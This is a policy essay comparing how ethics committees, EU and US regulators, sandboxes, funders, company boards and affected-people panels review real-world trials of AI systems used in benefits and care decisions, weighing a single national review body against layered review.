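The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) is a toolkit meant to help reviewers. The center, which works on the conduct of clinical trials, wrote it with WCG, a company that reviews studies for a fee. Their task force included staff from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, two drug companies, universities and hospitals.

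Under the toolkit, a committee first asks whether the project is research, whether it involves human participants, what the AI is for, what is known about it, whether anyone has analysed its risks, whether the study is exempt, and whether the risk is more than minimal. Further questions depend on whether the AI is at an early stage, in validation or in use. When the AI is in use, the committee should ask who checks its output before it affects a patient, and whether the software is "locked" or keeps learning. If it can change, the committee and the researchers should agree in advance what would trigger another review, a condition missing from Utah's agreement with Doctronic.

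This is good advice on timing and expertise, but somebody has to carry out the extra reviews. The MRCT Center accepts that committees may not get complete information about proprietary software. It tells them to consult experts on unfamiliar problems, but a committee with no budget may be unable to do that. The toolkit also covers only clinical research under American rules. The first question is whether a project is legally research, and if it is not, the review usually ends there. The toolkit would therefore not help with a benefits agency's trial that its managers call quality improvement.

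Ethics committees are weakest at representing the people a trial affects. The Common Rule requires at least one member who is not a scientist, but that person could be a lawyer who has never claimed a benefit. The stricter federal rules on prison research require the reviewing board to include a prisoner or a prisoners' representative, and most of its other members must have no association with the prison. A similar rule could put a benefit claimant on every committee that reviews a benefits trial.

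### Article 60 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, a regulator reviews some trials. The EU AI Act's *Article 60* covers tests of high-risk AI systems on real cases before anyone sells them or puts them into service. The organisation that develops the system, called the provider, has to go through these steps:

1. The provider writes a testing plan that sets out the aims, methods, places, people, length and monitoring of the test.
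2. It submits the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, in the country where the test will run.
3. The authority has 30 days to answer. If it stays silent, the test counts as approved, unless national law does not allow approval by silence.
4. The provider registers the test in an EU database. Tests in policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see.
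5. Subjects give their consent under Article 61.
6. The test runs for no more than six months. The provider can extend it by up to six months if it first notifies the authority and explains why.

The provider must appropriately protect subjects who are vulnerable because of their age or disability. Poverty is not on this list, although the American regulation mentions it. A benefit applicant with no savings therefore gets no special protection unless she qualifies for another reason.

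It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the AI's output effectively. This condition could rule out some designs. If an employer's AI rejects job-seekers and the employer fills the post the next day, nobody can effectively reverse the rejections. The employer could meet the condition by waiting two weeks before making an offer and having a recruiter reread rejected applications on request.

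Article 60 provides strong powers. The authority can inspect a test without warning, and under Article 76 it can suspend or end one. The provider must report any serious incident, and must suspend or end the test if it does not deal with the incident immediately. It is also liable for damage under ordinary liability law. But the Act's definition of a serious incident mainly covers deaths, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A wrongful hold that leaves a family without a month's income may not qualify.

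Approval by silence is the weakest part. An ethics committee that has not met has not approved anything, but a regulator with 40 testing plans and two people to read them could approve most of them by doing nothing, and the public would not know whether anyone had read them. National authorities may well lack capacity. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, gives delays in setting up national oversight as one reason for the changes.

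Article 60 also applies "without prejudice to any ethical review" that EU or national law requires, so the regulator's approval does not replace an ethics committee's. However, the clause does not create a new right to ethical review. If a country's law does not require a committee to review trials of benefits software, the provider needs only the regulator's approval.

Many trials of safeguards fall outside Article 60, which covers AI systems that are not yet on the market or in service. Article 60 probably does not apply if the vendor already sells the second check, or if the benefits agency wants to test human review of an AI it already uses.

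### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act originally covered only the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and public benefits. The European Union extended it to AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices, though existing laws on testing those products still apply. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

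A new Article 60a lets countries allow tests of AI in other products, such as cars, aircraft and machinery, under their own frameworks. These frameworks must include most of the Article 60 conditions, but not the one about reversing the AI's output, presumably because the physical effects of these products can't always be undone.

The Omnibus also postponed several deadlines, but not the starting date of Article 60.

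| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 60 applies to real-world tests | 2 August 2026 |
| Each country has at least one regulatory sandbox | 2 August 2027 |
| Main duties for high-risk uses such as benefits and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Main duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Public authorities' older high-risk systems must comply | 2 August 2030 |

Because of these dates, for 16 months the AI Act sets stricter rules for testing a system than for using it untested. A provider that wants to test a benefits system in spring 2027 needs an approved plan and the subjects' consent. If it skips the test and an agency starts using the system that spring, neither the provider nor the agency has to meet the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems yet, and they may have until August 2030 to do so. Data protection law applies in both cases.

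Lawyers could dispute how strict the law is even about tests, because the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply to benefits and recruitment until December 2027. A provider might argue that Article 60 covers no such systems until then, though a cautious provider would follow it anyway.

### The American memorandum on high-impact AI

The US government mostly relies on its agencies to supervise themselves. The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025), usually called M-25-21, sets the rules for AI that federal agencies use as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people. Its seven minimum practices are testing, impact assessments, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals, and feedback from users and the public.

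An independent reviewer must read the impact assessment, but the reviewer can be anyone in the same agency who did not help develop the AI. The official who accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments but can go ahead regardless.

A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices on four conditions:

- It is limited in scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer certifies that it may go forward, and the agency keeps a central record of the certification.
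- When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed decision.
- The agency follows the minimum practices where practicable.

Some exemption is reasonable, since an agency may need a pilot to find out what to write in its impact assessment. But this one relaxes the rules when the agency knows least about the AI. It does not limit how many people a pilot can include or how long it can last, and the words "when possible" and "where practicable" leave much to the agency's judgement. If only caseworkers use the second check, an agency could also argue that applicants do not "interact" with it and so have no right to opt out.

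The chief AI officer is poorly placed to review pilots independently. In its *Fact Sheet* (2025), the White House describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates" and asks them to promote adoption across their agencies. That job gives them a reason to certify a doubtful pilot.

The pilot exemption is also less transparent than a waiver, the memo's other way around the rules. A chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical work. Agencies must report each waiver to the White House budget office within 30 days and publish a summary. The memo has no similar requirement for pilot certifications, so an official who wants to avoid attention has a reason to call the project a pilot.

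Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's reporters contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs entered compliance information for 90 deployed uses and either retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage, where the requirements did not apply. The State Department retired a use it had earlier listed as a pilot.

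The Energy Department relabelled two of its AI uses as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. The Energy Department also had one of the few waivers, which excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos from independent review. FedScoop found in a separate report that several agencies had changed their entries in the government's full list of AI uses around the deadline.

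Some of these changes may be proper. A records system does not usually decide benefits, and under the memo, agencies must stop using AI that does not comply. FedScoop does not mention any agency relying on the pilot exemption, and it is unclear how many have, partly because agencies do not have to publish the certifications.

HHS, which runs the WISeR experiment, was among the departments that had neither posted an updated list nor answered FedScoop. A six-year experiment in six states would be hard to describe as having "limited scale and duration", but the memo contains no numerical limit that would exclude it.

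The American exemptions can also overlap. A federal agency's trial of the second check could avoid ethics committee review through the benefit program exemption and the seven practices through the pilot exemption. Applicants would then depend on the chief AI officer and whatever protection the agency found practicable.

### Regulatory sandboxes

Under the amended AI Act, a provider in a regulatory sandbox and the supervising authority agree on a plan that can include tests on real people. Data protection authorities take part when the AI uses personal data. The supervising authority can suspend a test if it finds a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce.

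This arrangement has advantages over an ethics committee. The regulator can ask for data every week, talk to the engineers and learn from one company's mistakes before it approves the next trial. It also has legal powers that a committee lacks.

But the European Union also gives sandboxes the aim of "facilitating and accelerating access to the Union market". If officials' success depends on how many products reach customers, they have a reason to let a struggling trial continue. Utah's AI office has a similar conflict, because it negotiates agreements with companies and then judges how well the pilots go.

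A regulator may need to promote its sandbox in order to have trials to supervise, because companies usually choose whether to join and few would do so if it offered only inspections. That is a reason for someone in the regulator's office to help companies, but it doesn't show that the same person should decide when to stop a trial.

The United States once had this problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety, until Congress divided those jobs between two agencies in 1974. A sandbox could make a smaller change by letting a separate team, with its own budget and manager, decide whether to pause a trial. The regulator could also publish how many trials it had refused, changed or stopped.

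### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Funders can ask about harms that ethics committees leave out. At Stanford University, researchers who apply for certain AI grants get no money until they have completed the Ethics and Society Review. They write a statement about how their project could harm society or particular groups, and how they will reduce the risk. A panel of academics from several fields reads the statement and may ask for changes.

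The panel can consider long-range effects, so it could ask what would happen if other states bought the second check and used it to justify sacking caseworkers.

Margaret Levi and the other designers surveyed researchers after the first year. Everyone who answered was willing to go through the review again, and 58% thought it had influenced the design of their project. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, possible misuse and unrepresentative data.

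Fewer than 30 researchers answered the survey, so the true share whose projects changed could plausibly be from 37% to 77%. They may also have answered politely because the process controls their funding. The survey suggests that the review was not a great burden, but the designers did not measure whether the projects did less harm.

The panel has most of its power before the university pays the grant. A funder could extend that power by paying first for a shadow test of the second check, and releasing the money for a live pilot only after the panel has seen the results. This would not work when a vendor or agency pays for its own trial.

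### Company boards

WHO reports that nearly every large technology company has an ethics committee, and that some companies pay outside committees instead. Company reviewers know the product and can keep up with its developers, but the company chooses and pays them, and can dismiss them. WHO says corporate committees may be a "poor substitute" for independent ones, and notes that many large technology companies have closed or downgraded their AI ethics teams in recent years.

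Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board with outside members. In 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small police pilot of drones armed with Tasers. Soon afterwards, following a school shooting in Texas, the chief executive announced that Axon would develop the drones anyway. Axon put the project on hold only after nine board members resigned and the plan drew public criticism, but members cannot resign every time the company overrules them.

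A paid outside committee still has a conflict of interest, because it may lose customers if it refuses too many studies. In 2009, undercover investigators from Congress's audit office made up a surgical gel and a study to test it on patients. Two committees rejected the study, but a commercial one called Coast IRB approved it.

A company board could have real power if someone outside the company enforced its decisions. The benefits agency could require in the vendor's contract that the trial stop when the board objects and that the vendor send the agency every objection. The vendor could still fill the board with friendly people, so the agency would want to choose some of the members.

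### Panels of affected people

People who have had a payment put on hold know things that other reviewers may not. For example, they may know that the agency's letters arrive after the deadline for replying, or that applicants without a printer cannot return the form. This knowledge is useful even if nobody on the panel has statistical training. WHO describes affected communities as a crucial source of information that ethics committees may lack.

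Panels usually only advise, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did. A supporter of a veto would say that advice is worth little when the panel's members bear the risk and the agency wants the savings. An agency that can overrule the panel can invite claimants to every meeting and still do what it had planned.

The Navajo Nation, an Indigenous nation in the south-western United States, has an effective veto over research. Researchers need approval from the Nation's review board to study people on its territory, and the Nation has had a moratorium on genetic research since 2002. Its elected government can change these rules if its citizens disagree. A panel of 15 benefit claimants is in a weaker position, because other claimants usually did not choose its members and cannot vote them out.

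A veto on a safeguard trial could also hurt the people it is meant to protect. A panel that opposed the agency's AI might refuse a trial of the second check, hoping to force the agency to abandon the AI. If the agency kept using the AI anyway, other applicants would lose any protection the second check might have given them.

Some useful powers fall between advice and a veto. Panel members could have votes on the committee that decides, and the right to see the trial's results each month. The panel could also have the right to pause a trial for 30 days while an independent reviewer considers its objection and publishes an answer. In Amsterdam, such a pause would have caused almost no delay, because the Participation Council objected about a year before the pilot was due to start.

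Panel members should be paid for their time and have help from a statistician they choose. The agency should not be able to abolish the panel while a trial is running.

### One specialised body or several layers

None of these bodies does well on all four tests.

| Reviewer | Independence | Competence | Voice for decision subjects | Power to stop a trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee | Fair | Often weak on AI and benefits | Weak | Strong, but seldom watching |
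| EU authority under Article 60 | Good | Varies by country | Mainly through consent | Strong |
| US chief AI officer | Poor | Good on AI | Weak | Fair |
| Sandbox regulator | Mixed | Good | Weak | Strong |
| Stanford's panel | Fair | Good | Weak | Little once the grant is paid |
| Company board | Poor | Good on the product | Weak | Usually none |
| Panel of affected people | Good if protected | Good on everyday effects | Strong | Usually none |

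One response is to create a single national body to review trials that affect people's income, work or care. It could employ statisticians, engineers and benefits specialists full time, and give a vote to people subject to the kinds of decisions being tested. Parliament or Congress could let the body review any trial above a certain level of risk, whether the organiser called the trial research, quality improvement or product testing. Vendors could not look for a friendlier reviewer, and the public would know whom to blame if the body made a bad decision.

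A national body would also learn faster. Suppose 50 agencies each run two trials a year, and one trial in 50 goes badly wrong. An agency's own committee would see a bad failure about once every 25 years, while the national body would see about two a year. It could warn other agencies when a vendor's software failed and check whether its own past decisions had been right.

Central review has some precedent in medicine. WHO cites FDA guidance that lets studies at several hospitals rely on one central committee, which avoids conflicting demands from different committees.

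The drawback of a single review body is that its mistakes affect every trial. If its members do not understand how caseworkers behave, no other reviewer will raise the questions they miss. A government that dislikes its decisions can cut its budget or appoint a more compliant chair. A backlog could hold up every trial in the country, and agencies would then press for trials to be approved automatically if the body does not respond in time.

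Layered review avoids depending on one group. An ethics committee could judge the risks and consent, a regulator the software, and a panel of claimants the effects on daily life. If each missed 30% of serious faults, independently of the others, the three together would miss only 2.7%. WHO also favours sharing the work, because funders, journals and regulators can deal with general problems that ethics committees cannot solve one study at a time.

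Real reviewers are rarely so independent of each other. If all three read the same summary from the vendor, they may all miss the same fault. Two of Smart Check's three approvals, for example, came from privacy specialists. Robodebt also went ahead despite several possible checks.

Extra layers of review also stop good trials. If three bodies each have a veto and each wrongly refuses 10% of sound proposals, together they will block about 27% of them. Extra layers are therefore easier to justify when each body answers a different question than when they all repeat the same review.

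Stopping a trial needs a different rule from approving one. If three bodies that meet monthly must all agree to stop the second check, another 10,000 applications could be processed before they do. A needless pause of the second check does little harm, so it would be safer to let any one of the bodies pause the trial at once and to make one named body responsible for deciding whether it restarts.
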